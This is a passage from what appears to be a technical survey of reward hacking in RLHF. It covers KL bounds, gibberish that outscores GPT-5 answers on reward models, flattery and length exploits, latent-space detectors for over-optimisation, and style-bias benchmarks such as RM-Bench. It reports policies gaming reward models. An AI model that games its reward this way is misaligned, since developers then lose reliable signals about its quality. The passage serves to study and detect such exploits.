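Raising the share of lists from 8% to 50%, roughly what Eisenstein and colleagues observed relative to their preference data, would add about 0.6 nats to the KL divergence from the reference policy. Opening every answer with a compliment that the reference policy uses 2% of the time would add 3.9. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* notes that a policy can also adopt a sycophantic tone with hardly any effect on the overall KL penalty.

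Leaving out punctuation lowers an answer's log-probability under the reference policy much more. If an answer lacks 20 punctuation marks that the reference policy would have written with 90% probability, each omission lowers the log-probability by at least 2.3 nats, or 46 in total. In practice the later omissions would lower it less, because the model adapts to the unpunctuated style. Most users would probably prefer missing commas to constant flattery, so the number of nats doesn't show how bad an exploit is.

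### How far best-of-n can drift

The bound on best-of-n quoted earlier, log n − (n − 1)/n, follows from a short calculation. Give each response a percentile u between 0 and 1 according to its score among the reference policy's responses. One random response is equally likely to fall at any percentile. The best of n falls at or below u only if all n do, which has probability uⁿ, so its density is n·uⁿ⁻¹. The KL divergence is the average of the logarithm of that density:

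KL = log n + (n − 1) · (average of log u) = log n − (n − 1)/n

since log u averages −1/n for the best of n. For n = 64, this gives 4.16 − 0.98, or about 3.2 nats.

Gao and colleagues, like many others, used the formula as if it were exact. *Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy* (Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues, 2024) proves that it is only an upper bound. The calculation assumes that every percentile belongs to a different response, but when a policy often repeats itself, the same response covers many percentiles. If the policy has only two possible responses, each with a probability of one half, the true KL divergence never exceeds 0.69 nats, however large n is. The formula is nearly exact for long responses, because the policy rarely produces the same one twice.

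Another result from the same paper explains better why mild selection rarely reaches gibberish. Let F(y) be the chance that a reference response scores no higher than y, and F⁻(y) the chance that it scores strictly lower. Provided no two responses tie, best-of-n returns y with probability

F(y)ⁿ − F⁻(y)ⁿ

The difference F(y) − F⁻(y) is the probability of y under the reference policy, so best-of-n can make a response at most n times as likely. The same limit applies to any group of responses. If the reference policy writes gibberish once in a million responses, best-of-64 returns it at most 64 times in a million, even if the reward model scores gibberish above everything else. At n = 60,000, the largest value Gao and colleagues tried, gibberish could make up about 6% of the returned responses.

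Reinforcement learning has no such limit. A policy with the same KL divergence of 3.2 nats could write that one-in-a-million gibberish in 27% of its responses, because KL is an average and a few very improbable kinds of text can account for all of it. Gao and colleagues found that, without a KL penalty, the divergence grew roughly with the square of the number of training steps, whereas best-of-n reaches only about 10 nats even at n = 60,000. They advise against using KL to compare how hard different methods have optimised.

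A KL penalty makes gibberish less likely but does not rule it out. The ideal policy multiplies each response's probability under the reference policy by e^(r/λ), up to normalization. If the reference policy writes gibberish with probability e⁻ᴷ, and gibberish scores Δr points more than ordinary text, the two become about equally common when λ = Δr/K. For one-in-a-million gibberish with a 5-point advantage, this happens at λ = 0.36. If the gibberish has a probability of e⁻¹⁰⁰⁰, λ has to fall to 0.005.

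Whether a penalty is enough therefore depends on how quickly errors grow as text becomes rarer. *Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) distinguishes light-tailed errors, where huge errors are extremely rare, from heavy-tailed ones, where they are more common. With an exponential tail, the penalty in nats rises in proportion to the error, so a policy cannot gain much extra reward without a large penalty. With a heavy tail, the reward rises faster than the penalty, and a policy can gain a lot by writing a few responses with enormous errors. Kwa and colleagues prove that some policies can then reach arbitrarily high reward despite the penalty while being no more useful than the reference policy. The reward models they measured appeared to have light-tailed errors, which is reassuring about ordinary training with a penalty.

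### Gibberish that scores well

The search by Zhang and colleagues had no such penalty and steered the policy away from readable text from the start. It therefore shows how far reinforcement learning can go without restraint, but not what a normal training run would produce. The table gives average scores on the two reward models they attacked. The Llama-based one ranked first on RewardBench 2, a newer version of RewardBench.

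| Text | Llama-based reward model | Qwen-based reward model |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5's answers | +17.48 | +8.12 |
| Random tokens | −3.42 | −7.94 |
| Gibberish found by the search | +43.78 | +14.81 |

One prompt asked for a five-sentence story about a girl and her dog. The policy trained against the Llama-based model responded by repeating programming terms such as "Concat" and "BrowserAnimationModule" among fragments of several languages. This response scored 43.75, while GPT-5's story scored 30.63.

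Random tokens score low, so looking unnatural evidently doesn't earn a high score by itself. On the Llama-based model, none of the random sequences beat GPT-5's answer to the same prompt, and on the Qwen-based model only 1% did. Before training, the search's output did even worse, averaging −18.15 on the Llama-based model. A perplexity filter would probably flag both the random tokens and the winning gibberish, although their scores differ by 47 points.

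The failure was also much larger on the Llama-based model than on the Qwen-based one. The score gap between GPT-5's answers and random tokens gives a rough common scale. The gibberish beat GPT-5 by 1.3 times that gap on the Llama-based model and by 0.4 times on the Qwen-based one.

Zhang and colleagues did not ask raters to judge the outputs, but nobody would mistake the printed examples for answers. The experiment therefore shows a failure that people can see, but without cross-scoring it doesn't measure transfer. The winning patterns looked different on the two models, but the search may have found different patterns by chance, and both models might respond to either. Patterns that mean nothing to people can still transfer, as those in Ilyas and colleagues' altered images did from one classifier to another.

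### Outliers inside the reward model

Perplexity and KL both depend on how likely the wording is. Another approach is to examine the reward model's internal representation of a response just before it calculates the score. An exploit written in ordinary words might still have an unusual representation.

Miao, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *InfoRM*, built a reward model with this in mind. It squeezes each response through a narrow layer, an "information bottleneck", before scoring it. Training maximises

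I(S; Y) − β · I(X; S | Y)

where X is the text, S its compressed representation and Y the raters' choice. I is mutual information, the amount that one quantity reveals about another. The first term rewards the layer for keeping whatever helps to predict the raters' choices, and the second penalises it for keeping anything else.

To detect over-optimisation, Miao and colleagues compare the trained policy's responses with the reference policy's in this compressed space. They group the trained policy's responses into clusters, measure the distance dᵢ from the centre of each cluster to the nearest reference response, and add up the distances, weighted by the number of responses in each cluster:

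CSI = Σ |Cᵢ| · dᵢ

In a run against a standard reward model, this Cluster Separation Index jumped between steps 600 and 700 and stayed high. Since the index is a sum, it also grows with the number of responses, so only batches of equal size are comparable.

Miao, Ding and colleagues (2025), in *Information-Theoretic Reward Modeling for Stable RLHF*, replaced the index with a statistical test. If μ is the mean of the reference responses' representations and Σ is their covariance matrix, a response with representation s has the squared Mahalanobis distance

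D² = (s − μ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (s − μ)

Mahalanobis distance, D, measures distance relative to how much ordinary responses vary in each direction. If their standard deviation is 10 in one direction and 0.1 in another, a one-unit shift is trivial in the first and extreme in the second. If the representations are roughly normally distributed, D² follows a chi-squared distribution, which gives a p-value for each response. The researchers flag responses with p below 0.01 and report their share. About 1% of ordinary responses should be flagged by chance, so only a share well above 1% is a warning.

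They tested the method on four language models and 15 datasets. Responses that GPT-4 had labelled as reward hacking lay far from the reference responses, while other responses from the same trained policies stayed close. GPT-4 labelled the responses using a list of known faults, including excessive caution, missing the point, and wordy or repetitive text. Many responses with these faults are fluent, so the method can catch exploits that a perplexity filter would miss.

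However, the list didn't include flattery, so we can learn little about it from the results. The method may miss it, because the bottleneck keeps whatever predicts the raters' choices, including flattery if raters like it. A flattering response might not stand out from ordinary well-liked ones, at least until the policy takes flattery to extremes. A real improvement could also be an outlier if the reference policy never wrote anything like it.

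The method also needs a bottleneck reward model, because outliers in a standard one did not reliably match the responses that GPT-4 had labelled. A developer could train a bottleneck model separately and use it to monitor a policy trained against a different reward, as Miao and colleagues did. But an outlier in that model's latent space shows only that the policy has moved away from its earlier behaviour, not how many reward models would overrate the response.

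*Adversarial Reward Auditing for Active Detection and Mitigation of Reward Hacking* (2026) describes a more direct detector. One policy searches for exploits in a fixed reward model, while a second network, the auditor, learns to recognise them from the reward model's internal representations. During later training, the auditor reduces the reward for suspicious responses. Because it detects resemblance to known exploits rather than unusualness, it should be less likely to penalise a good new style, but it might miss a new kind of exploit. The auditor uses representations from only one reward model, so it cannot show whether another would have the same flaw.

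### Whether readers notice

To measure human recognition, readers see one response at a time and say whether anything looks wrong with it. Some of the responses should be ordinary, because readers will flag a few of those too, and the flag rate on exploits needs to be compared with that false-alarm rate. Recognition is different from preference, since a reader may notice heavy formatting and still like the answer, or dislike an answer without finding it odd.

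Readers can easily miss an exploit that works on several models. In *Reverse Engineering Human Preferences with Reinforcement Learning*, Alazraki, Tan and colleagues (2025) found that fluent optimised responses got higher scores from several language-model judges, yet readers flagged these responses about as rarely as ordinary ones.

### Naturalness and the kind of error

Adversarial and systematic exploits can each use strange or normal-looking text, so you can't always tell them apart by how the text looks. The following table gives examples of all four combinations.

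| | Error mostly confined to one model | Error shared by several models |
|---|---|---|
| Looks strange | Gibberish inside a long answer | Empty stock phrases repeated throughout a mathematics solution |
| Reads normally | An off-topic but fluent reply | Lists, padded summaries, wordy replies that never answer the question |

The stock phrases come from Rentschler and Roberts's experiment, in which evaluators from several model families accepted them. Only one reward model in Eisenstein and colleagues' group overrated the off-topic reply. Text without punctuation falls somewhere between the two rows, since anyone can read it. Nemotron 340B overrated it and Llama-Nemotron 70B did not, but Bukharin and colleagues had selected the text partly because the second model scored it low.

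Most over-optimised text from ordinary training probably belongs in the bottom row. In Bukharin and colleagues' controlled trial, such text was often good, with only minor quirks, so its appearance is of little help in identifying it. Model-specific errors can still accumulate while the text stays fluent. When Eisenstein and colleagues trained policies to summarise Reddit posts, their reward models increasingly disagreed about how to rank the policies' outputs, especially when the KL penalty was weak and the reward models had different pretraining seeds. The summaries' visible faults were extra length and copying rather than gibberish.

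Strange-looking text may still be weak evidence that an exploit is adversarial, because preference data include little very unusual text and each network extrapolates to it differently. Measuring the strength of this evidence would require collecting exploits from ordinary training, sorting them by whether they transfer, and comparing how often each kind looks strange. If, hypothetically, 60% of adversarial exploits and 20% of systematic ones looked strange, a strange appearance would triple the odds that an exploit is adversarial. None of these studies provides the real percentages.

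The measures are more useful for choosing safeguards. A simple filter may catch an exploit with high perplexity, and a quick manual check will too if the exploit is also obvious to readers. If an exploit requires only a nat or two of KL, a penalty strong enough to prevent it would also prevent many improvements, so the reward needs correcting.

A strange feature may also be unrelated to the high score. Gao and colleagues point out that a policy can change in ways that increase KL without affecting either the proxy or the gold reward. Matched pairs can show whether the feature affects the score. If restoring a response's missing punctuation doesn't lower its score, the omission was a side effect, and something else in the text caused the high score.

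## What style-bias benchmarks measure

A matched pair tests one suspected feature. Style-bias benchmarks use a fixed public set of these pairs, so researchers can check dozens of reward models for the same bias, usually a preference for length or formatting. If most of the models favour the same style, the bias is systematic. A low score can have other causes, such as a flaw in the pairs or a reward model that can't identify the better content.

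Older benchmarks mixed style and quality because their builders usually took the good response from a strong language model and the bad one from a weaker model. A reward model could therefore do well by recognising the strong model's style. For example, *Fast-Slow Thinking RM* (2026) reports that in RewardBench's mathematics pairs, the preferred answer often puts the final result in a box, and the rejected one puts it after the words "# Answer". *UNMASK* (Ravuru and Srivastava, 2026) used an automated search and also found surface patterns associated with the labels in the successor, RewardBench 2.

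### How RM-Bench is built

RM-Bench (Liu, Yao and colleagues, 2024) has 1,327 prompts and takes both responses from the same language model, GPT-4o, wherever possible.

| Domain | Prompts | Correct response | Wrong response |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chat | 129 | GPT-4o's answer | The same answer with a factual error inserted |
| Mathematics | 529 | A GPT-4o solution with the right result | Another GPT-4o solution with a wrong result |
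| Code | 228 | A GPT-4o program that passes its tests | Another GPT-4o program that fails them |
| Safety, harmless requests that sound alarming | 157 | A helpful GPT-4o answer | A refusal by GPT-4o, instructed to be over-cautious |
| Safety, harmful requests | 284 | A refusal by GPT-4o | A compliant answer from an uncensored Llama model |

For each chat pair, people checked that the answer meant to be correct was correct and that the other contained the intended error. The last row breaks the single-generator rule, so a reward model could still do well there by distinguishing GPT-4o's writing from Llama's.

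The researchers then made three versions of every response. The first was GPT-4o's usual output, a long answer in Markdown, the markup that produces headings, bullet points and bold type. GPT-4o then removed the Markdown to make a detailed plain version, and summarised that version to make a concise one. Pairing each of the three correct versions with each of the three wrong ones gives nine comparisons per prompt.

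| | Wrong, concise | Wrong, detailed | Wrong, detailed with Markdown |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Correct, concise** | Normal | Hard | Hard |
| **Correct, detailed** | Easy | Normal | Hard |
| **Correct, detailed with Markdown** | Easy | Easy | Normal |

Accuracy is the share of comparisons in which the reward model scores the correct response higher. In the easy comparisons, the correct response is longer or more formatted than the wrong one. In the normal comparisons, the two responses match in style, and in the hard ones, the wrong response is longer or more formatted.

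One of the prompts asks what happened to Schrödinger's cat, a thought experiment that illustrates quantum superposition. The reward model URM-LLaMa-3-8B scored a correct one-sentence answer at 4.48. Replacing "superposition" with "entanglement" made the answer wrong but lowered the score by only 0.01, to 4.47. Adding a closing phrase about the paradoxical nature of quantum mechanics to the wrong answer raised its score by 0.19, to 4.66.

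### The first results

In October 2024 the highest average, 70.1%, belonged to Skywork-Reward-Llama-3.1-8B. Its overall figures of 89.0%, 74.7% and 46.6% conceal large differences between domains.

| Domain | Easy | Normal | Hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chat | 94.7% | 80.0% | 33.9% |
| Mathematics | 87.6% | 65.9% | 28.4% |
| Code | 75.9% | 56.9% | 30.7% |
| Safety, harmless requests | 96.4% | 93.4% | 89.6% |
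| Safety, harmful requests | 98.9% | 98.8% | 97.2% |
| Overall | 89.0% | 74.7% | 46.6% |

The overall hard accuracy is close to 50% only because the safety pairs pull it up. In the other three domains it averages 31%.

### Why accuracy below 50% matters

A reward model that can't distinguish correct responses from incorrect ones should score about 50%. If a model identifies the correct response in a share k of the comparisons and guesses in the rest, its accuracy is k + (1 − k)/2, which can't fall below one half. Random errors in the scores also pull accuracy towards 50% but not below it, because an error that is equally likely to favour either response can't produce a majority for the wrong one.

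A reward model that scores below 50% must consistently favour something the wrong responses have. Chance does not plausibly explain Skywork's 28.4% in mathematics. Even if the three hard comparisons for each prompt counted as one, a model that guessed on 529 prompts would nearly always score within about 4 points of 50%.

Such a score shows that the error has a direction, but not that other reward models share it, since one network could come to favor long answers by accident. Comparing models gives better evidence that the error is shared. Of the 36 models in the full results, 32 were more accurate on the easy comparisons than on the hard ones, and 26 fell below 50% on the hard ones. Many of the 36 share a base model or training data, but if the errors were quirks of individual networks, about as many models would still have erred in one direction as in the other.

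### Separating content from style

Hard accuracy depends on how well a reward model recognises correct content as well as on how much it likes the wrong response's style. A rough calculation, which is not in the RM-Bench paper, can separate the two. Assume that the correct response's score minus the wrong one's is the sum of a content signal c, a style shift s that helps in easy comparisons and hurts in hard ones, and normally distributed noise with a standard deviation of 1. Then

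easy accuracy = Φ(c + s), normal accuracy = Φ(c), hard accuracy = Φ(c − s)

where Φ(t) is the share of a standard normal curve that lies below t. Writing z for the inverse of Φ, we get

c = [z(easy) + z(hard)] / 2 and s = [z(easy) − z(hard)] / 2

For Skywork's overall figures, z(0.890) is 1.23 and z(0.466) is −0.09, so the content signal c is about 0.57 and the style shift s is about 0.66. Hard accuracy falls below 50% exactly when s exceeds c, as it does here. The calculation does not use normal accuracy, so we can check it by comparing the predicted normal accuracy, Φ(0.57) or 72%, with the observed 74.7%.

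| Reward model and domain | Content signal | Style shift | Normal accuracy, predicted | Normal accuracy, observed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Skywork, overall | 0.57 | 0.66 | 72% | 74.7% |
| Skywork, chat | 0.60 | 1.02 | 73% | 80.0% |
| Skywork, mathematics | 0.29 | 0.86 | 61% | 65.9% |
| Skywork, code | 0.10 | 0.60 | 54% | 56.9% |
| SOLAR, overall | 0.35 | −0.16 | 64% | 67.6% |

The predictions are all a few points too low. Responses in different styles probably differ in more ways than responses in the same style, which would make the easy and hard comparisons noisier than the normal ones.

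Skywork's hard accuracy is slightly lower in code than in chat, although its style shift is much smaller in code. It could barely distinguish working programs from faulty ones, so even a moderate bias toward long, formatted answers decided most of the comparisons. More training on code might raise its hard accuracy without changing its style bias.

SOLAR-10.7B, a chat model, has the opposite bias, towards short, plain responses. Its accuracy was 57.5% on easy comparisons, 67.6% on normal ones and 69.4% on hard ones. Its hard accuracy is 23 points higher than Skywork's, although its content signal is weaker. The bias helped on the hard comparisons, where the correct response is the shorter or plainer one. In mathematics, it lowered SOLAR's easy accuracy to 44.5%. If a benchmark published only the hard comparisons, models with this bias would get higher scores because of it.

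### How far the bias depends on data and domain

Most of the models favour length and formatting, but to very different degrees. Some of the models that Liu, Yao and colleagues tested came from one base model, Tulu 2 13B, and four preference datasets of 60,000 comparisons each. Each dataset produced an ordinary reward model and a second model trained by direct preference optimisation (DPO). DPO trains a policy directly on the comparisons, and the implied reward for a response depends on how much more likely the response is under the trained policy than under the reference policy. The table gives easy and hard accuracy, and the style shift calculated as above.

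| Preference dataset | Reward model, easy / hard | Style shift | DPO model, easy / hard | Style shift |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HH-RLHF | 69.2% / 49.7% | 0.25 | 53.6% / 69.6% | −0.21 |
| StackExchange | 86.7% / 23.7% | 0.91 | 79.5% / 37.2% | 0.58 |
| Nectar | 61.5% / 45.4% | 0.20 | 86.7% / 25.4% | 0.89 |
| Chatbot Arena 2023 | 87.0% / 15.5% | 1.07 | 82.8% / 29.5% | 0.74 |

The reward models in the second column share a base model, so the difference between 0.20 and 1.07 comes mainly from the data, apart from variation between training runs. The training method matters too, since changing it reversed the direction of the bias on HH-RLHF, a dataset of comparisons for helpfulness and harmlessness.

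Nectar's small figure for the reward model is misleading because it averages two opposite biases that largely cancel. In chat, the model got 74.5% of the easy comparisons right and 15.9% of the hard ones, a strong preference for long, formatted answers. In mathematics it got 32.1% and 63.6%, the opposite preference. Another model, InternLM2-20B, showed almost no style bias in mathematics (64.9% easy, 67.4% hard) but a severe one in chat (92.4% and 23.7%). A developer who suspects a style exploit should therefore check the score for the domain where the policy produces it, not the overall score.

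### Scores in 2026

Reward models have improved a great deal since then. Skywork-Reward-V2-Llama-3.1-8B-40M, an 8-billion-parameter model, scores 97.6% on easy comparisons, 96.9% on normal ones and 93.5% on hard ones, according to a comparison reproduced in *Patterning in Practice* (Wang, Donoway and Murfet, 2026). Its average of 96.0% is well above the 91.5% that *Skill-RM* (2026) reports for a method that uses the general language model Qwen3.5-27B as the judge.

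By the same calculation, the new Skywork model has a content signal of 1.75 and a style shift of 0.23, compared with 0.57 and 0.66 for the 2024 model. Most of the gain in hard accuracy came from the better content signal. Changing only the content signal would have raised the 2024 model's hard accuracy to about 86%, while changing only the style shift would have raised it to about 63%.

The new series shows the same pattern. The versions built on Qwen3 8B and Llama 3.1 8B have nearly equal style shifts (0.44 and 0.39) but different content signals (0.96 and 1.49). Their scores on the hard comparisons, 70.1% and 86.5%, therefore differ mainly because of content signal, not style bias. A reward model with a high hard score can still have a style preference, which would matter whenever a policy produces two responses of similar quality. The smallest model in the series, with 0.6 billion parameters,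 is right on only 54.8% of the hard comparisons.

### Pairs matched for length

RM-Bench varies only length and Markdown. Liu, Yao and colleagues mention biases it misses, such as one reward model's strong preference for code without an explanation. *HARVE* (Liu, Bo and colleagues, 2026) introduces RewardHackBench, which covers a wider range. Its 1,203 pairs span 13 subcategories in five groups: fake or unsupported authority, broken reasoning, sycophancy, off-topic answers, and polished writing that hides a flaw.

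The first three groups contain 784 new pairs about law, policy and compliance. Two attorneys drafted or revised the questions and good answers. GPT-5-mini then rewrote each good answer to introduce one fault while keeping its length and structure, and three law students reviewed the results. The faulty answers are on average 1.01 times as long as the good ones, so a preference for longer answers can't explain a failure. The other 419 pairs come from an existing benchmark, LLMBar.

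Eight open reward models chose the good answer in 67.5% to 84.1% of the 967 test pairs. The best was a Skywork model built on Llama 3.1 8B. But the same researchers found that it was right on only 33% of RM-Bench's hard comparisons in chat and code, and 37% in mathematics. Its style bias apparently did little harm when the two answers matched in length.

The failures were also less consistent across models than the length bias. Accuracy was below 50% in only 10 of the 104 combinations of model and subcategory, and those 10 were spread over five models. In the subcategory that strips the caveats out of an answer, GRM-Llama-3.2-3B chose the good answer in only 21.4% of pairs, which is too low to be chance even with 70 pairs, while InternLM2-20B chose it in 77.1%. In one of the fake-authority subcategories, accuracy ranged from 33.9% for a small Skywork model to 98.4% for InternLM2-20B. Another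 small Skywork model from the same series scored 85.5%. A consistent preference for the wrong answer can thus be specific to one or two models. The scores don't show whether it comes from the base model, the data or a single training run.

One weakness of these pairs is that GPT-5-mini rewrote only the faulty answers, so any habit of its writing appears on only one side of each pair. Rewriting the good answers with GPT-5-mini too, as in the double-rewriting method, would remove most of this difference.

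### Pairs in which people chose the shorter answer

Liu, Miao and colleagues (2026), in *BIASREDUCER*, built Arena-StyleConflict from Chatbot Arena votes without rewriting any responses. The benchmark is a sample of 1,000 response pairs from English, single-turn conversations without code. In each pair, the user chose one response even though the other was at least 1.3 times as long and had at least as much Markdown. The table compares five reward models' scores on the benchmark with their accuracy on RM-Bench's hard chat comparisons.

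| Reward model | RM-Bench, hard chat | Arena-StyleConflict |
|---|---|---|
| GRM-Llama3.2-3B | 32.6% | 36.2% |
| Skywork-Reward-V2-Qwen3-1.7B | 31.5% | 22.9% |
| GRM-Llama3.1-8B | 30.5% | 34.1% |
| InternLM2-7B | 19.1% | 50.7% |
| RM-Mistral-7B | 16.5% | 20.3% |

The argument about scores below 50% doesn't apply to the 32.8% average on Arena-StyleConflict. In RM-Bench, a test or a known fact determines which response is correct. In Arena-StyleConflict, a user's vote determines it, and the researchers selected the pairs based on those votes. If 60% of users would choose the longer response in every pair of a certain kind, the benchmark would keep only the pairs in which the voter was one of the other 40%. A reward model that had learned the majority's preference perfectly would always score the longer response higher, so its accuracy on these pairs would be 0%.

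A mirror set of pairs with the same difference in style, but in which the user chose the longer response, would fix this. If a reward model picks the longer response in 80% of the conflict pairs and 82% of the mirror pairs, it is responding to style and hardly at all to what people liked. If the figures are 50% and 90%, it is following people's judgements quite well.

Differences between models on the same 1,000 pairs are still informative. RM-Mistral picked the longer response far more often than InternLM2-7B did, yet the two score about equally badly on RM-Bench's hard chat comparisons. One possible reason is that InternLM2-7B overrates length only when the difference is extreme, as in RM-Bench's chat pairs, where a detailed response is about ten times as long as a concise one. Another is that longer answers in real conversations also differ in content, which InternLM2-7B may judge better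 than RM-Mistral does.

### Whether style is irrelevant to quality

RM-Bench assumes that a correct response is better than a wrong one in any style. This is hard to dispute when the wrong response is a program that fails its tests. But in chat, a hard comparison may pair a correct 40-token answer with a 400-token answer that contains a single mistake, and some readers would learn more from the longer one. Nobody asked people to choose between the two. A low chat score therefore means that a reward model's preferences depart from correctness, but they may still match those of human raters.

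People in Bharadwaj and colleagues' study usually preferred structured responses but not longer ones, so the style biases toward formatting and length may have different causes. A preference for Markdown could come largely from rater bias, and a preference for length mostly from shared extrapolation error. RM-Bench's hard accuracy averages the two, but its nine comparisons could partly separate them. Comparing a concise correct response with a detailed plain one tests length alone, and comparing a detailed plain response with a Markdown one tests mainly formatting.

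Length is sometimes a valid sign of a better response. Wang, Donoway and Murfet reduced a reward model's style bias by changing the weights of its training comparisons, which raised its overall hard accuracy from 42.4% to 56.6%. But its easy accuracy on harmless requests that sound alarming fell from 96.3% to 52.2%. The correct response to these requests is a full answer and the wrong one is a brief refusal, so a model that had learned to discount length could hardly tell which was correct. The researchers traced most of the damage to a small group of training comparisons in which length had been a useful clue because the rejected response was a short refusal.

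Length weakly predicts which response people prefer. In open preference datasets, raters chose the longer response 56% to 63% of the time, according to figures cited in the same paper. A reward model that can't judge the content should therefore lean slightly towards the longer response on ordinary text. RM-Bench pairs every style with every other equally often, so length doesn't predict the correct response there, and even a reward model with only this slight lean should lose some accuracy on the hard comparisons. Skywork leans much more strongly. Its style shift of 1.02 in chat means that, with no content signal, it would choose the longer or more formatted response about 85% of the time, though the differences in length are also far larger than in ordinary data.

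### What the rewriting changes

The calculated style shift includes everything that GPT-4o changed when it rewrote the responses. The average lengths suggest that it changed a good deal.

| Average tokens, correct / wrong | Concise | Detailed | Detailed with Markdown |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chat | 40 / 40 | 351 / 406 | 423 / 489 |
| Safety | 25 / 29 | 172 / 183 | 385 / 438 |
| Mathematics | 319 / 321 | 500 / 504 | 720 / 720 |
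| Code | 503 / 488 | 628 / 623 | 664 / 658 |

GPT-4o was told to remove the Markdown without changing the content, but the safety responses lost more than half their length, which is more than removing asterisks and heading marks can explain. In the item on Schrödinger's cat, the Markdown version of the correct answer explains the sealed box, the radioactive atom and the poison, while the plain version omits this explanation. A reward model that scores the Markdown version higher may be responding to the explanation rather than the formatting.

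The concise versions lose even more information. One harmless request asks how to bomb an enemy base in the video game Battlefield 3. The detailed answer names the game and its character classes. The concise one recommends airstrikes and tanks without mentioning a game, so a reward model might mark it down as dangerous, and the benchmark would count that as a style bias. Rewriting can also hide an error. In a programming item, the detailed wrong answer falsely states that Python's rounding function rounds halves away from zero. The concise version drops that sentence and leaves only the faulty code.

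In chat, the wrong detailed responses are also about 16% longer than the correct ones. The wrong response therefore has a slight advantage in two of the three normal comparisons, and a reward model that gives longer responses higher scores will look a little worse at judging content than it is.

These side effects mostly distort the style shift. They distort the content signal less, because GPT-4o rewrote the correct and wrong responses in the same way and each style appears equally often in both groups. Double rewriting would measure style more cleanly. GPT-4o would put the Markdown back into the plain versions, and the researchers would compare the results with the plain versions.

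## What benchmark scores say about exploits found by optimisation

The best reward models now get more than 90% of RM-Bench's hard comparisons right, but a policy could still find much to exploit in them. A benchmark measures how often a reward model errs on pairs chosen in advance, whereas optimisation pushes a policy towards the largest error it can reach. Benchmarks are good at detecting common errors, including most style biases, but they can easily miss a rare error that a policy would find and then repeat in every answer.

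### Why a test misses what a search finds

Suppose a reward model greatly overrates one response in 10,000 and scores all the others correctly. On a benchmark of 1,000 pairs, this error lowers the accuracy only if the model overrates the incorrect response in a pair, because overrating the correct one still ranks the pair correctly. The probability that at least one of the 1,000 incorrect responses is overrated is 1 − 0.9999¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 9.5%. Even then, the accuracy would probably fall only from 100% to 99.9%.

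The table compares this benchmark with searches through the same kind of text. The last row uses 512 responses per training step, the batch size in Zhang and colleagues' gibberish search, and assumes the exploit stays just as rare until the policy first produces it.

| Test or search | Responses that could reveal the error | Chance that at least one does |
|---|---|---|
| Benchmark of 1,000 pairs | 1,000 | 9.5% |
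| Best-of-64, one prompt | 64 | 0.6% |
| Best-of-10,000, one prompt | 10,000 | 63% |
| Best-of-60,000, one prompt | 60,000 | 99.8% |
| Reinforcement learning, 100 steps | 51,200 | 99.4% |

Best-of-64 finds the exploit for only 0.6% of prompts, but reinforcement learning can find it for many more, because each high-scoring response makes similar responses more likely in the next step.

Even a perfect benchmark score is weak evidence that a reward model has no exploitable errors. If the model makes no mistakes on N pairs, the 95% upper limit on its error rate is about 3/N, or 0.3% for 1,000 pairs. Showing that the rate is below one in 10,000 would take about 30,000 pairs without a mistake. These limits apply only to text like the benchmark's, and a policy can start to produce quite different text during training.

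Accuracy also ignores the size of an error, although a policy gains far more from a large error than from a small one.

A benchmark can also miss errors that are not adversarial. For example, several language-model judges shared the error of being fooled by made-up usage policies, but few benchmarks would happen to include such a policy.

### Benchmark scores and trained policies

The direct way to evaluate a reward model is to train a policy against it and measure how good the policy is. *How to Evaluate Reward Models for RLHF* (Frick, Li and colleagues, 2025) calls this the gold standard but too expensive to do routinely. A benchmark is a cheaper substitute, so its scores ought to predict how good the trained policies will be.

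Liu, Yao and colleagues compared RM-Bench scores with policy performance for the four Tulu reward models trained on different preference datasets. Each reward model had a matching policy, trained with the same settings by proximal policy optimisation (PPO), a standard reinforcement-learning algorithm. RM-Bench scores correlated at 0.55 with the policies' performance in mathematics, code and safety (p = 0.07). For the original RewardBench, the correlation was 0.21 (p = 0.51).

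These p-values are consistent with 12 data points, presumably four reward models in three domains. With 12 independent points, the 95% interval for the correlation would run from −0.03 to 0.85 for RM-Bench and from −0.41 to 0.70 for RewardBench. These intervals overlap so much that the results are only weak evidence that RM-Bench predicts better. Points from the same reward model are not independent, so the true uncertainty is probably larger. The researchers also used hard accuracy for mathematics and safety but normal accuracy for code, reasoning that code varies less in style. That is reasonable, but another choice might have given a different correlation.

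In a second comparison, which is more relevant to exploits, the researchers measured how much each policy's score on Arena-Hard-Auto, a chat benchmark, fell when the scoring adjusted for length and Markdown. Scores fell less for policies whose reward models had higher hard accuracy in RM-Bench's chat domain. One would expect this if a style bias in the reward model passes to the policy. But with only four models, even a perfect match between the two rankings would occur by chance one time in 24.

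Wen, Lou and colleagues (2024), in *Rethinking Reward Model Evaluation*, had more data but a more artificial set-up. They trained ten reward models from Llama 3 8B, after reversing a different share of the preference labels for each. Every model took a turn as the gold reward, with the other nine as proxies, which gave 90 combinations. For each, the researchers compared the proxy's accuracy on RewardBench with the share of the possible improvement that a policy achieved:

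(gold score of the policy trained on the proxy − initial gold score) / (gold score of a policy trained on the gold reward − initial gold score)

Accuracy correlated with this share at 0.75 for best-of-n and at 0.64 for PPO without a KL penalty, but reward models with similar accuracy could still produce policies of quite different quality. In mathematics, a proxy's accuracy predicted the best-of-n results fairly well (a rank correlation of 0.61) but hardly predicted the PPO results (0.15).

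To see what accuracy misses, it helps to work out when it would be enough. Suppose the proxy score is the gold score plus independent noise, and both are normally distributed. Wen, Lou and colleagues solve this case numerically, but it also has a simple formula. If ρ is the correlation between the proxy and gold scores for responses to the same prompt, then

accuracy = 1/2 + arcsin(ρ)/π

and each extra point of proxy score brings ρ² points of gold score on average. An accuracy of 75% would mean that half of any gain in proxy score is real, and an accuracy of 90% would mean that about 90% of it is. The gold score would never fall, and a benchmark would tell a developer all there is to know.

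Some combinations in the experiment did not follow this pattern. Best-of-n hardly ever lowered the gold score when the gold reward was the model trained on unaltered labels. But when the gold reward was a model trained with 15% of the labels reversed, the gold score fell for nearly every proxy, including proxies about as accurate as those in the first case. The errors of these proxies must have grown towards the top of the score range, which average accuracy on ordinary pairs does not show.

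The experiment probably understates the problem because all ten reward models started from the same language model, so an error they all inherited would count as correct.

The researchers also varied which responses the test compared. The most predictive tests compared middling responses with poor ones for best-of-n, and very good responses with middling ones for PPO, probably because PPO pushes the policy further up the range. A test predicts better when its responses resemble those the search will reach, but nobody can know in advance which responses a long search will reach.

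### Which benchmark designs track over-optimisation

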